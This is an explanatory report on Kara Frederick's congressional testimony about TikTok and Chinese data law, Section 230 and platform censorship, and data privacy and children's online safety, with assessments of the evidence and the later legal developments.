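# Kara Frederick's congressional testimony and media commentary on Big Tech and AI

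## Frederick's background and her 2019 Senate testimony on TikTok and China

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy analyst who testified to Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024 about the conduct of large technology companies and made much the same case on television and in print. Her background is in counterterrorism. She spent six years as an analyst at the Department of Defense, deployed three times to Afghanistan to support special operations forces, and also worked as an intelligence analyst for the Naval Special Warfare Command. She then helped create and lead Facebook's counterterrorism analysis program. By 2019 she was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that works mainly on defense.

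Frederick ran the Tech Policy Center at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from May 2021 to January 2025, according to her financial disclosure on ProPublica's *Kara Frederick* page. The incoming Trump administration then picked her as a senior policy advisor to the deputy chief of staff. In its annual staff list, the White House (2025) placed her under the deputy chief for policy and also listed her as a special assistant to the president. She was still on the staff in December 2026, advising on national security policy.

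Congressional committees mostly hear from people they have invited. The majority's staff choose most of a panel, and the minority usually names at least one witness. Each witness files written testimony, summarizes it aloud, and takes questions from members, who typically get five minutes each. Members can also send further questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing.

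Frederick's 2019 testimony was about China and did not address Section 230, the subject of much of her later testimony. Section 230 is a 1996 law that gives online platforms two protections. The first stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The second shields a platform from civil liability when it removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material.

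### The argument from Chinese law

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Terrorism on November 5, 2019. The company discussed most was TikTok, the short-video app of the Beijing company ByteDance. TikTok sent no witness, and lawmakers spent much of the session berating it for that, according to Engine's startup policy newsletter, *Startup News Digest 11/08/19* (2019).

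TikTok instead sent the senators a letter saying that it stored American users' data in the United States and Singapore, not in China, and that no government directed how it moderated content. Hawley was unimpressed. "All it takes is one knock on the door of their parent company," he said, according to Delaney's article *The latest Chinese tech threat to US security?* in the South China Morning Post. The witnesses largely agreed with him and with Sheldon Whitehouse, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, so the senators heard little in TikTok's defense beyond the letter.

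Frederick's written testimony, *How Corporations and Big Tech Leave Our Data Exposed to Criminals* (2019), gave the legal reasoning behind Hawley's point about a knock on the door. Her argument held even if TikTok was telling the truth about its servers, because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, and Chinese law binds the company and its staff there wherever the data is stored. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese organizations and citizens to cooperate with "state intelligence work." The Cybersecurity Law of the same year adds spot inspections, security audits, and rules on keeping data inside China. Frederick expected a Foreign Investment Law, due in 2020, to end the exemption that foreign-owned companies in China had enjoyed. After that, she wrote, China's Cybersecurity Bureau could examine any data on communications networks in China without an official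 request.

Frederick argued that a Chinese company would have no recourse if it wanted to refuse a government demand for data. She made this point most clearly in her later written answers, where she compared ByteDance with Apple. In 2016, Apple resisted an FBI demand, and then a court order, for data in the investigation of the San Bernardino attack. It could do so because it could appeal to independent courts. ByteDance would have neither independent courts nor a free press to take up its complaint.

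Frederick described two possible links between the company in Beijing and the data abroad. She cited a Quartz article by David Carroll, according to which TikTok's privacy policy had allowed it to share data with affiliates in China until February 2019. She also said that software from a Chinese company might contain a "backdoor," a deliberate hidden entrance, or a "bugdoor," an entrance that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and that a later update could introduce a flaw that was absent at first.

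Article 7 supports the argument better than the Cybersecurity Law does. As Frederick described it, the Cybersecurity Law covers data on networks in China, and TikTok said the American data was not there. Article 7 applies to people and firms, so it covers an engineer in Beijing who can log in to an American server. But the testimony cites no case of Beijing demanding American users' data from ByteDance and getting it. It describes a legal power, and the reader has to judge how likely the Chinese state is to use it.

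Frederick had more concrete evidence on censorship. She noted that leaked documents indicated TikTok had suppressed material on Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence, and possibly on the Hong Kong protests and the detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang.

Frederick mentioned AI only in passing. She said China was exporting AI-related surveillance technology together with the laws that govern its use, and gave the example of Vietnam, which tried to implement a cybersecurity law modeled on China's in 2018. She also warned that machine learning "will give malign actors the ability to turn data into insights." This bears on TikTok because trivial records of viewing habits and locations are of little use to an intelligence service until software can find patterns in them. Her remaining example was an American company, IBM, which she wrote had scraped millions of photographs from the hosting site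 Flickr without the knowledge of the people concerned. That example supports privacy rules in the United States but doesn't involve China.

She made four recommendations:

1. Congress should require agencies to review imports of information and communications technology for "systemic risk." The criteria would include the rule of law, a free press and independent courts in the vendor's home country, and the reviews would keep untrusted vendors from collecting Americans' data.
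2. Lawmakers should write data protections into law, with limits on how long anyone may keep data and special treatment for biometric data such as face images. They should also explore a national privacy framework.
3. Technology companies should adopt rules for the use of their products abroad, above all in dealings with authoritarian governments, and report to Congress on them. Sanctions under the Magnitsky Act and the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, could punish abuse.
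4. Government should invest early in the security of digital infrastructure.

Frederick's recommendations did not include a ban on TikTok, though the first could have led to one. She was already skeptical of "country-agnostic" rules, which treat all countries alike, because she thought the problem lay in the Chinese system of government.

### Written answers to the senators

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, complained that ByteDance's letter revealed little about what the company would do under pressure from the Chinese government. He asked Frederick whether to believe the letter and whether American data centers kept the Chinese government from accessing data. In answers published in *Questions for the Record* (2019), Frederick wrote that storage in the United States "can mitigate, but not prevent" access. Access depended on the Chinese government's leverage over people who could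 reach the data as well as on where the servers were.

Frederick was more careful in her answers than in her testimony. She testified that data on Chinese networks "will" soon be open to inspection, but in her answers she said it "could" be if the authorities carried out the law as written. She also acknowledged that ByteDance itself might not know how they would apply the law.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, was then considering conditions on how ByteDance ran TikTok. Blumenthal also asked whether any condition could give real assurance. Frederick thought the committee would struggle because it has no control over how China applies Chinese law, but that it could make the data harder to exploit, as it had when it made a Chinese firm sell the dating app Grindr. This is probably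 her most consequential answer, because if no condition on ByteDance can give assurance, the options left are to accept the risk, force a sale or ban the app. She did not draw that conclusion in 2019. She declined to answer two other questions, on why a 2015 US-Chinese agreement against commercial hacking had failed and on whether indictments worked better than sanctions, saying they were matters for the intelligence agencies or outside her expertise.

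Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked how hostile actors could use advertising data in an election. Frederick said they could combine location records with political leanings to find partisan voters in a swing district, then send them false information about polling places just before the vote. She agreed that transparency would help and suggested labeling foreign state-run bots and disclosing where ads come from.

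Blumenthal's last question was whether Twitter had been right to bar China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, from advertising. Frederick instead addressed removing content, writing that it was appropriate for American companies to remove, if they chose, "verified disinformation" that a foreign state spreads through influence campaigns. Her answer was limited to verified falsehoods from foreign states, and two years later she attacked the platforms' broader "misinformation" policies before a House subcommittee.

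### The call for a ban

By March 2023 Frederick was at Heritage, and import reviews no longer seemed enough to her. Her *TikTok Generation* (2023), a Heritage policy paper, calls a wholesale ban on TikTok's American operations "the only viable option" and proposes that allied countries eventually follow. The paper repeats her legal argument from 2019 and reprints part of the testimony in a footnote, but the evidence had grown considerably since then.

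Some of it concerned the Chinese state's hold on ByteDance. In April 2021 the government had acquired 1 percent of the company's main domestic subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. A 2020 Justice Department court filing described an internal Communist Party committee through which the party exercised influence. Forbes had found more than 300 LinkedIn profiles of TikTok and ByteDance employees with ties to Chinese state media.

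The most telling evidence was about access to user data. Recordings of 80 internal TikTok meetings, obtained by BuzzFeed News, indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed non-public data on American users, including birthdays and phone numbers, over at least four months in 2021 and 2022. ByteDance also admitted in 2022 that employees had accessed journalists' data. Frederick described this as a whole initiative to monitor the locations of at least two American reporters, probably to find out who had leaked to BuzzFeed. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* gives a narrower account of the admission, in which employees accessed the data during an internal investigation and TikTok presented this as a breach of policy.

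Other evidence is weaker. Internet 2.0, a cybersecurity company, scored TikTok at 63.1 out of 100 on its malware-analysis tool, the worst of more than 20 apps, against an average of 28.8. The score reflects trackers and weaknesses in the code, not who receives the data.

Frederick also developed her earlier remark about machine learning. She argued that China could combine TikTok data with records from hacks linked to the Chinese state, such as those of the Office of Personnel Management, the insurer Anthem, the credit bureau Equifax and the Marriott hotel chain. AI tools could then quickly sort the combined data and map Americans' habits and social networks. As evidence that Beijing would do this, she cited Xinjiang, where the authorities already merge biometric records with details such as unusual electricity use. The paper says only that China "could" use Americans' TikTok data this way.

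The same gap appears in her discussion of the recommendation algorithm, the software that selects what each user sees. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, had said that the Chinese government had the ability to control it. Frederick concluded that it would be "naive" to think Beijing had not taken advantage. Her conclusion was a guess, though perhaps a fair one about an authoritarian government.

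Public evidence has not shown that Beijing misused Americans' data. It does show that ByteDance employees in China could and did access that data, which makes TikTok's 2019 assurance about server locations seem rather irrelevant. It also shows that the company used such data against reporters for its own purposes. Both findings support Frederick's warning that where the data was stored would not settle the matter. The argument linking ByteDance's conduct to the Chinese state still rests on Chinese law and the Communist Party's general conduct. During the later litigation, the US government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had coerced TikTok into manipulating what Americans saw.

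The American Civil Liberties Union and other free-speech groups argued that a ban would silence Americans who spoke through TikTok and cut others off from speech they wanted to hear, and that the government should first have to prove a serious, concrete harm. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets presidents impose sanctions, but an amendment exempts "informational materials" such as films and photographs. A federal judge relied partly on that exemption when siding with TikTok against Donald Trump's attempted ban in 2020. Frederick called the exemption a loophole and asked Congress to deny it to platforms under the influence of a hostile state, while her opponents would say it was working as intended.

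Their other objection was that a general privacy law would protect Americans' data from every company and every government, without closing anything down. Frederick's own paper partly supports this, conceding that many American companies' data practices were exploitative and that a ban would not be sufficient because other apps can send TikTok data about people who have never installed it. She replied that American companies answer to courts and a free press, and she wanted a data-protection law as well as a ban. Her reply is reasonable on privacy, but it does not address the speech objection, which concerns how much proof a government needs before it closes a medium that about 170 million Americans use.

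The paper also proposed a "country-neutral" framework for judging foreign platforms, although Frederick had dismissed country-agnostic approaches in 2019. The change is smaller than it sounds, because one criterion is the platform's home jurisdiction, and a platform from an adversary nation would trigger action almost automatically.

### The sale of TikTok

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. According to ComplexDiscovery, the law designated TikTok by name and let the government require the sale of apps controlled by a foreign adversary or bar them from American app stores. This went further than anything Frederick had asked for in 2019 but not as far as her 2023 position, since TikTok could stay if ByteDance gave up control.

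The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices relied on the danger to Americans' data and accepted the government's judgment that China might exploit its control over ByteDance, even if it had not yet done so. Frederick's 2019 argument had a similar structure. The Court ruled on how much proof the Constitution required for this law without deciding how likely the harm was.

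TikTok went offline for about a day. Trump, back in office, then extended the deadline several times while his administration worked toward a sale. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and created TikTok USDS Joint Venture. According to Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture*, the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX together hold about 45 percent, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent. The venture is responsible for data security, the algorithm and content moderation in the United States. Frederick, who was on the administration's staff, had rejected this arrangement as inadequate less than three years earlier.

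It is hard to tell whether the deal meets her original concern in 2019, which was who can access the data and which government can pressure them. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes plans to retrain the algorithm on American data alone, but also a separate company, still under ByteDance, that would employ some of the US staff. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank with hawkish views on China, doubts that the deal rules out backdoors. Earlier attempts to audit the app stalled because its code was so large, and Project Texas, Oracle's previous effort to wall off American data, allegedly still let ByteDance employees access it. Gordon observed in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (2026) that the new arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance itself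 proposed years ago.

Critics of the original law are dissatisfied with the sale too. New America's *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) presents the sale as a sign of how easily governments give up democratic principles in the name of pragmatism. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had called the law rushed and shortsighted, but he regards the security risk as real. In a May letter to the venture's president, Markey (2026) complained that after four months the company had disclosed little about its safeguards against Chinese manipulation of the algorithm.

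The government has since relaxed its precautions. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that TikTok no longer counted as a "covered application" under the separate ban on TikTok on government devices, which Hawley wrote. On August 11 the White House budget office withdrew the 2023 directive that enforced the ban (China Money Network, *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift*, 2026). Mike Masnick pointed out on the blog Techdirt that the statute is still in force and that ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of the business (Masnick, Bode and Gellis, *bytedance*). Users never had to switch to a new app. Masnick says this suggests the whole alarm was a "moral panic", but someone who accepted Frederick's 2019 argument could take the same facts as grounds for keeping the device ban.

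## The 2021 House hearing on Section 230 and censorship

On December 1, 2021, Frederick, by then at Heritage, testified about Section 230 to the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. The subcommittee was considering four bills, according to the Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable*. The most disputed was a Democratic bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which would end a platform's immunity when the platform knowingly or recklessly recommended personalized content that contributed to physical or severe emotional injury.

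Most of the attention went to Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had secretly copied many internal documents and given them to Congress and securities regulators. In *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said that Facebook's products "harm children, stoke division in our communities, threaten our democracy." Haugen thought the company spread too much harmful material. Frederick, also a former Facebook employee, had nearly the opposite complaint, that it suppressed too much lawful speech.

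In her spoken statement, Frederick called Big Tech an "enemy of the people," a phrase Donald Trump had often used about the news media. The phrase does not appear in her written testimony, which is more measured and makes a longer argument. The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage's Kara Frederick Testifies Before Congress on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021) quotes the examples she gave in the spoken statement. In one, Facebook deleted the account of the mother of a Marine killed in Afghanistan after she criticized President Biden's withdrawal. The company said the deletion was a mistake and restored the account.

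### The argument

Frederick began that written testimony, *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021), by claiming that the largest companies now act as publishers while keeping an immunity Congress had intended for another purpose. She quoted Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who had called Section 230 a legal advantage for "one set of political actors."

The law's history counts against this view. Matthew Wood, general counsel of the advocacy group Free Press Action, also testified that day. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Matthew F. Wood* (2021), recalled two court decisions from the 1990s that together suggested a service that moderated anything could be liable for everything its users posted. Congress passed Section 230 to remove that penalty for moderating, so a platform that removes some posts and keeps its immunity is doing what the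 law was meant to allow. Frederick could still argue that the law had turned out badly, and she did write that it had outlived its original purpose.

Her second point was about the companies that sell computing infrastructure. After the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores. Parler's website kept working until Amazon Web Services stopped hosting it. Frederick concluded that a few executives who control the lower layers of the internet "can pull the plug on entire companies." She said Parler had since recovered less than 4 percent of the users it had gained just before the removal.

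Amazon's decision to stop hosting Parler is a good example of concentrated power, but a less clear example of political censorship. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts inciting violence, and a federal judge refused to order the company to restore service. Parler found another host and was back online in about a month. None of Frederick's proposals dealt specifically with hosting.

She then argued that moderation fell mainly on conservatives, citing a count of 53 actions against Republican members of Congress for every one against a Democrat. The Biden administration openly pressed platforms to remove what it called misinformation, so Frederick thought it no longer made sense to treat moderation as a purely private choice.

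At the hearing, Frederick illustrated this with a White House briefing from July 2021. *Facebook whistleblower tells Congress that divisive content is rewarded* (Aguirre, 2021) reports her saying that officials had named posts and accounts they wanted removed, and that all of them were gone within a month. She seems to have meant the accounts of a dozen prominent opponents of vaccination. The White House did pressure Facebook, and its press secretary, Jen Psaki, had said it was flagging problematic posts for the company. But Frederick overstated the result. Facebook said that August that it had removed some of the twelve people's accounts and left up others that were not breaking its rules.

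### What her proposals would change

Frederick wanted the First Amendment to be the standard for any reform. Her main proposal was to end a company's immunity when it "censors" based on political views. Courts now dismiss most suits over removed posts early, often without examining the company's motive. Under her rule, a user could allege a political motive, and the company might have to hand over internal records and defend its reasons. Someone would also have to decide which removals were political, which could be hard when a post, such as one claiming that vaccines kill people, is both a medical falsehood and a political opinion.

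She also wanted to delete the words "otherwise objectionable" from Section 230's protection for removals. Volokh (2021), a UCLA law professor who also testified, analyzed a Republican draft bill that dropped the same phrase. In his reading, platforms would lose federal immunity for blocking constitutionally protected material that isn't sexual, violent or harassing. The draft would clearly let states forbid political discrimination by platforms, though it would not forbid it itself.

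Frederick's version might achieve less than that. Her edit would not change Section 230's rule on publishers, which many courts have also used to dismiss suits over removals. A plaintiff would still have to identify a law that the removal broke. Wood asked "sue for what?" about people harmed by posts that stay up, but someone whose post was removed has the same problem.

Another proposal was a sunset clause, under which Congress would revisit Section 230 at least every seven years. If Congress failed to renew the law, the immunity would lapse. That would give reformers leverage, because the companies could no longer benefit from deadlock. It would also leave small forums and review sites unsure whether Congress would renew their legal protection.

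Finally, companies would report their moderation methods and decisions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with a public version. The reports would cover wrongful removals, how the algorithms work, and the effects of any sudden changes to them. Section 230 does not currently require this. Frederick wanted the FTC to deter political discrimination "without expanding and weaponizing federal government power," but she did not explain how an agency could judge a company's political fairness without gaining that kind of power.

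Some of Frederick's other ideas would not require changing Section 230. She suggested treating a company's failure to keep its promises as possible fraud or breach of contract. Courts already allow some claims like this, and Wood cited a case in which a company promised a user that it would take material down and then did not. Frederick also wanted companies to be liable for the "truth banners" they attach to posts. Section 230 generally does not protect these banners because they are the platform's own speech.

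Frederick complained that the Taliban and Iran's supreme leader could post freely, and she wanted platforms to give priority to policing terrorists and "their cheerleaders." This conflicts with her aim of taking away platforms' discretion to remove lawful speech, because much praise of terrorists is lawful in the United States.

### Evidence on political bias

The 53-to-1 figure came from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative media-monitoring group. Christianity Daily's *Big Tech Censors Conservatives In Congress More Than It Does Liberals 53-1* traces it to a study by the journalist Alec Schemmel, published on the MRC's site NewsBusters in October 2021. The study compares how often platforms acted against members of Congress from each party. Frederick's testimony gives only the ratio, not the number of cases or what the members had posted.

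The ratio also does not account for how often each party's members posted or how many of their posts broke a rule, so it is equally consistent with a biased platform and an even-handed one. It is probably fragile too, because a single missed case would change it drastically if the Democratic count was only one or two. In *No, it's not proof of "bias"*, Molloy (2020) had already objected to an earlier MRC count because "rules disproportionately affect rulebreakers." Molloy was writing for Media Matters, a liberal group as partisan as the MRC, but the objection is sound.

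Frederick's most interesting evidence came from Facebook's own research, reported by The Wall Street Journal. It found that removing two internal tools that reduced the reach of right-wing sites would raise "very conservative" traffic by tens of percent. According to the Journal, one tool limited material spread by hyperactive users and the other limited posts that people tended to share without reading. Neither rule mentions politics, but both reduced the reach of right-wing sites more. Whether that is bias depends on whether one judges a rule by its wording or its effects.

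Her other numbers are weaker evidence. An analysis of third-party data suggested that Breitbart's visibility in Google searches fell by 99 percent between the 2016 and 2020 election cycles, but the size of the drop does not show why Google ranked the site lower. In an MRC study, one in six Biden voters said they would have voted differently if they had known about suppressed stories, a result that relies on people's guesses about their own behavior.

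Her stronger evidence was two decisions that the companies later reversed. In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which its chief executive soon said was wrong. These were serious mistakes on matters of public importance, and both worked against views more common on the right. They don't show how often such mistakes happened or whether fewer of them affected the left.

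*False Accusation* (2021), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had concluded ten months before the hearing that no trustworthy large-scale study showed removals for ideological reasons. This described the research fairly, but outsiders had little access to the companies' records, so the lack of such a study proved little. Frederick's reporting requirement would have helped settle whether such removals happened.

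Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published better research in Nature in 2024. They followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By mid-2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, so Frederick was right that enforcement fell more heavily on conservatives. But the Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when the researchers used quality ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people or from Republicans alone. A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore also have produced a gap. The researchers could not see why Twitter suspended any particular account, so their results do not rule out bias as an additional cause.

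A platform can suspend more conservatives and still promote the ones who remain. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues studied this kind of amplification in an experiment on Twitter, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2022. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed, and the researchers compared the reach of politicians' posts in that feed and in the algorithmic one. In six of seven countries, including the United States, the algorithm gave the mainstream right a larger boost than the mainstream left. In Canada it raised the reach of Conservatives by 167 percent and of Liberals by 43 percent. Twitter had released these results in October 2021, several weeks before Frederick testified, and they are hard to reconcile with her account of platforms that consistently suppress the right. The researchers, several of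 whom worked for Twitter, could not explain why the algorithm's effect differed between left and right.

In a newer experiment, published in Nature in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who switched to it moved toward more conservative positions on some issues. Elon Musk had bought the company before the experiment, so it is not evidence about the company's conduct in 2021.

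There is also some evidence of bias in moderation. Justin Huang and colleagues at the University of Michigan found in 2024 that volunteer moderators on Reddit were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. The result may not apply to Facebook's staff, since Reddit's moderators are unpaid users with wide discretion, but it makes Frederick's suspicion more plausible than the NYU report suggests.

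### The responses

Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the full committee's senior Republican, was Frederick's main ally. She pressed Haugen to say yes or no on whether Haugen supported the censorship of constitutionally protected speech, then turned to Frederick for support. McMorris Rodgers's proposal, written with Jim Jordan of Ohio, would take the largest companies out of Section 230 and put them under separate rules, according to House Energy and Commerce Republicans' *Leader Rodgers*. Like Frederick, she wanted more disclosure and a way for users to challenge removals. She called the Democrats' algorithms bill "a thinly veiled attempt to pressure companies to censor more speech."

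Haugen told Rodgers that she favored fact-checks alongside content and that there were "better solutions than censorship," as The Washington Times (2021) reported. In the longer answer quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *House Republicans Press Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen, Democrats On Big Tech Censorship*, she said she wanted to rebuild the systems around family and friends, which would limit the spread of bad material without anyone having to judge it. Her position was closer to Frederick's than the exchange made it sound. Haugen and Frederick also agreed about TikTok, which Haugen said was "designed to be censored," according to Marcy Gordon's *House hearing on social media reform with Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021).

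Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, said Republicans at the hearing wanted "a license to lie," but he did not single out Frederick. He added that deliberate lies are not free speech under the Supreme Court's decision in New York Times v. Sullivan. That claim is too broad. Under Sullivan, public officials can win libel suits over deliberate or reckless falsehoods, but the Court has since held that the First Amendment protects many lies that harm no one in particular.

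Wood did not mention Frederick in his spoken statement, which Free Press (2021) published, but he gave the fullest answer to her case. He argued that Section 230's two protections depend on each other. Without immunity for what users post, platforms would want to approve posts in advance, and without immunity for moderation, they would hesitate to remove hateful ones. He said people with unpopular views would lose most, because powerful opponents could threaten the platform with a lawsuit. Wood was open to a narrower change that would make platforms liable for distributing material they knew to be unlawful.

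Lyons (2021), a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, also warned in *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet* that weakening Section 230 might protect Facebook from competition, because large companies can absorb the cost of more lawsuits and new competitors can't. Frederick had seen this danger and asked Congress to allow for smaller firms, but she didn't say how.

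### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment restrains government, and a private company has its own right to decide what speech it carries. Frederick gave two replies to this argument. She said that America has a culture of free speech broader than the legal right, and that companies with so much control over debate can damage it. She also said that the argument "ignores current overt collaboration" between officials and companies.

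Her second reply is somewhat persuasive, because officials should not be able to get a company to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. But it doesn't support her remedy. If Facebook removed a post because the White House pressured it, ending Facebook's immunity would punish the company and not the officials. Her 2021 proposals included no limit on what officials may ask of platforms.

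In 2024, the Supreme Court considered government pressure on platforms, or jawboning, in Murthy v. Missouri. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials over their contacts with platforms. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials, because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a platform to restrict their posts and was likely to do so again. The Court noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and in some cases had begun before the officials contacted them. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Weeks earlier, in National Rifle Association v. Vullo, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

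Moody v. NetChoice concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate content. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that choosing and ordering posts for a feed such as Facebook's is expressive activity, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better ideological balance.

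Moody greatly reduces what Frederick's main proposal could achieve, although the case did not involve Section 230 and Congress may have more freedom to withdraw an immunity than a state has to impose a rule. Ending the immunity would help a suspended user only if some other law made the suspension illegal, and a state law against political discrimination in feeds would now probably fail. Moody does less to weaken her ideas about fraud and breach of contract, because they would hold companies to their own promises.

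### Developments since 2024

The companies have provided more evidence of government pressure. In an August 2024 letter to Jordan, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed his staff for months to remove COVID-19 content, including satire, and that he regretted not speaking out more. He said the decisions about what to remove had been Meta's own.

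In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and loosened the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Users would instead write Community Notes, a system borrowed from X in which a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Frederick got much of what she wanted without any change in the law. The announcement came two weeks before Trump returned to office, and Trump told a reporter that Zuckerberg was probably responding to threats Trump had made.

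The new system may not end the complaints. Thomas Renault and colleagues found in 2025 that notes on X had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Users write these notes, so it is hard to attribute the difference to liberal fact-checkers.

In October 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held two hearings on jawboning, titled *Shut Your App*. Eric Schmitt of Missouri, who had filed the Murthy lawsuit as his state's attorney general, said the suit had uncovered "one of the largest censorship operations in American history." According to Tech Policy Press's *Transcript* of the first hearing, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, wanted the committee to look at the FCC. The FCC's chairman was now Carr, whom Frederick had quoted in 2021. In September he had threatened action against broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC had briefly taken Kimmel off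 the air.

The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, planned a bill to make it easier to sue the federal government over censorship. The bill fits Frederick's complaint about official pressure better than her own proposals did because it targets the officials, and it would apply to administrations of either party. Tech Policy Press's *Transcript* of the second hearing, where Meta and Google executives appeared, quotes a warning that such a law must not interfere with "legitimate contacts between governments and companies."

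Section 230 has hardly changed. On the day Frederick testified, ITIF's *Section 230 Hearing Demonstrates the Deep Partisan Divide on Online Speech Issues* (2021) identified the obstacle as the two parties' contradictory goals for reform. In April 2024 the committee's leaders from both parties promised an update but offered no specific bill, according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Members Promise Update for Section 230* (2024). The next month Rodgers and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed letting the law expire at the end of 2025 to force a negotiation. That deadline passed with the law intact. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment.

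The sunset is the part of Frederick's plan with support from both parties, but Congress has enacted none of her changes to Section 230. In February 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" and asked users to report how platforms had treated them. Congress, meanwhile, added a duty to remove content with the Take It Down Act of May 2025. Platforms must take down sexual images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, within 48 hours of the subject's request.

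## The 2024 House hearing on data privacy and children

Frederick testified again on April 17, 2024, before the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce. Rodgers, her main ally in 2021, was by then chair of the full committee. The subcommittee was considering ten bills, but members asked mostly about two. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) was a draft general privacy law that Rodgers had written with Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would place duties on platforms that minors use. Frederick supported both.

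### Privacy as the "lynchpin"

Frederick called data privacy "the lynchpin upon which every piece of tech policy legislation will hinge," quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data* (2024). The idea is that many complaints about Big Tech start with the data the companies collect. A platform records what each person watches, clicks on and scrolls past, and its recommendation algorithm uses those records to predict what will keep that person on the app. The resulting feed is hard for children to put down, and it lets the company control which news and opinion adults see. The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Expert Testifies Before House Committee Regarding Data Privacy* (2024) quotes Frederick's opening statement, in which she said a national data-protection law would weaken companies' incentives to "recruit kids"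 and to shrug off fines.

APRA centered on data minimization. Companies could collect, keep or otherwise handle personal data only as needed to provide a product the customer had requested, or for one of 15 listed purposes, such as market research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). People could see, correct, delete and export their data, and opt out of targeted advertising. Companies would need express consent before passing on sensitive data, which included health information, precise location and anything about a child under 17. The largest data holders would also have to assess the effects of their algorithms. The bill would override many state privacy laws.

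KOSA dealt with platform design. The largest platforms would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to keep their features from contributing to harms such as eating disorders, compulsive use and sexual exploitation. Platforms would have to give minors the strongest safety settings by default, let them turn off personalized recommendations, and offer parents supervision tools.

Privacy is probably less central than Frederick said. Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance, another witness, pointed out that a privacy law alone cannot deal with like counts, endless scrolling or beauty filters. APRA might also have left recommendation systems largely intact, because a company could argue that a personalized feed is the product its users requested and that it needs their viewing history to provide it. The draft let people opt out of algorithms only when they were used for decisions on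 matters such as housing, jobs and credit.

In June, Frederick also applied the idea to politics. She said in the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Tech Experts Applaud American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) that data collection by companies like Google and Meta was "at the root of nearly every challenge we face as conservatives." Heritage added that data minimization would make it harder for the companies to help the government target citizens. That is plausible for surveillance but not for censorship, which was her subject in 2021, because a platform can delete someone's post without having a profile of them.

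### Her answers to members

Rodgers asked why Big Tech should have to assess its algorithms. Frederick answered that private companies "shouldn't be considered sacrosanct" because they can infringe people's rights as governments can. She added that the public sees only what the companies want it to see, according to SIFMA's *Legislative Solutions to Protect Kids Online and Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024), a summary by a securities-industry trade group. The April draft required companies to look for unequal effects by political party registration as well as by race and sex. The assessments might therefore have produced some of the evidence on political bias that was missing in 2021.

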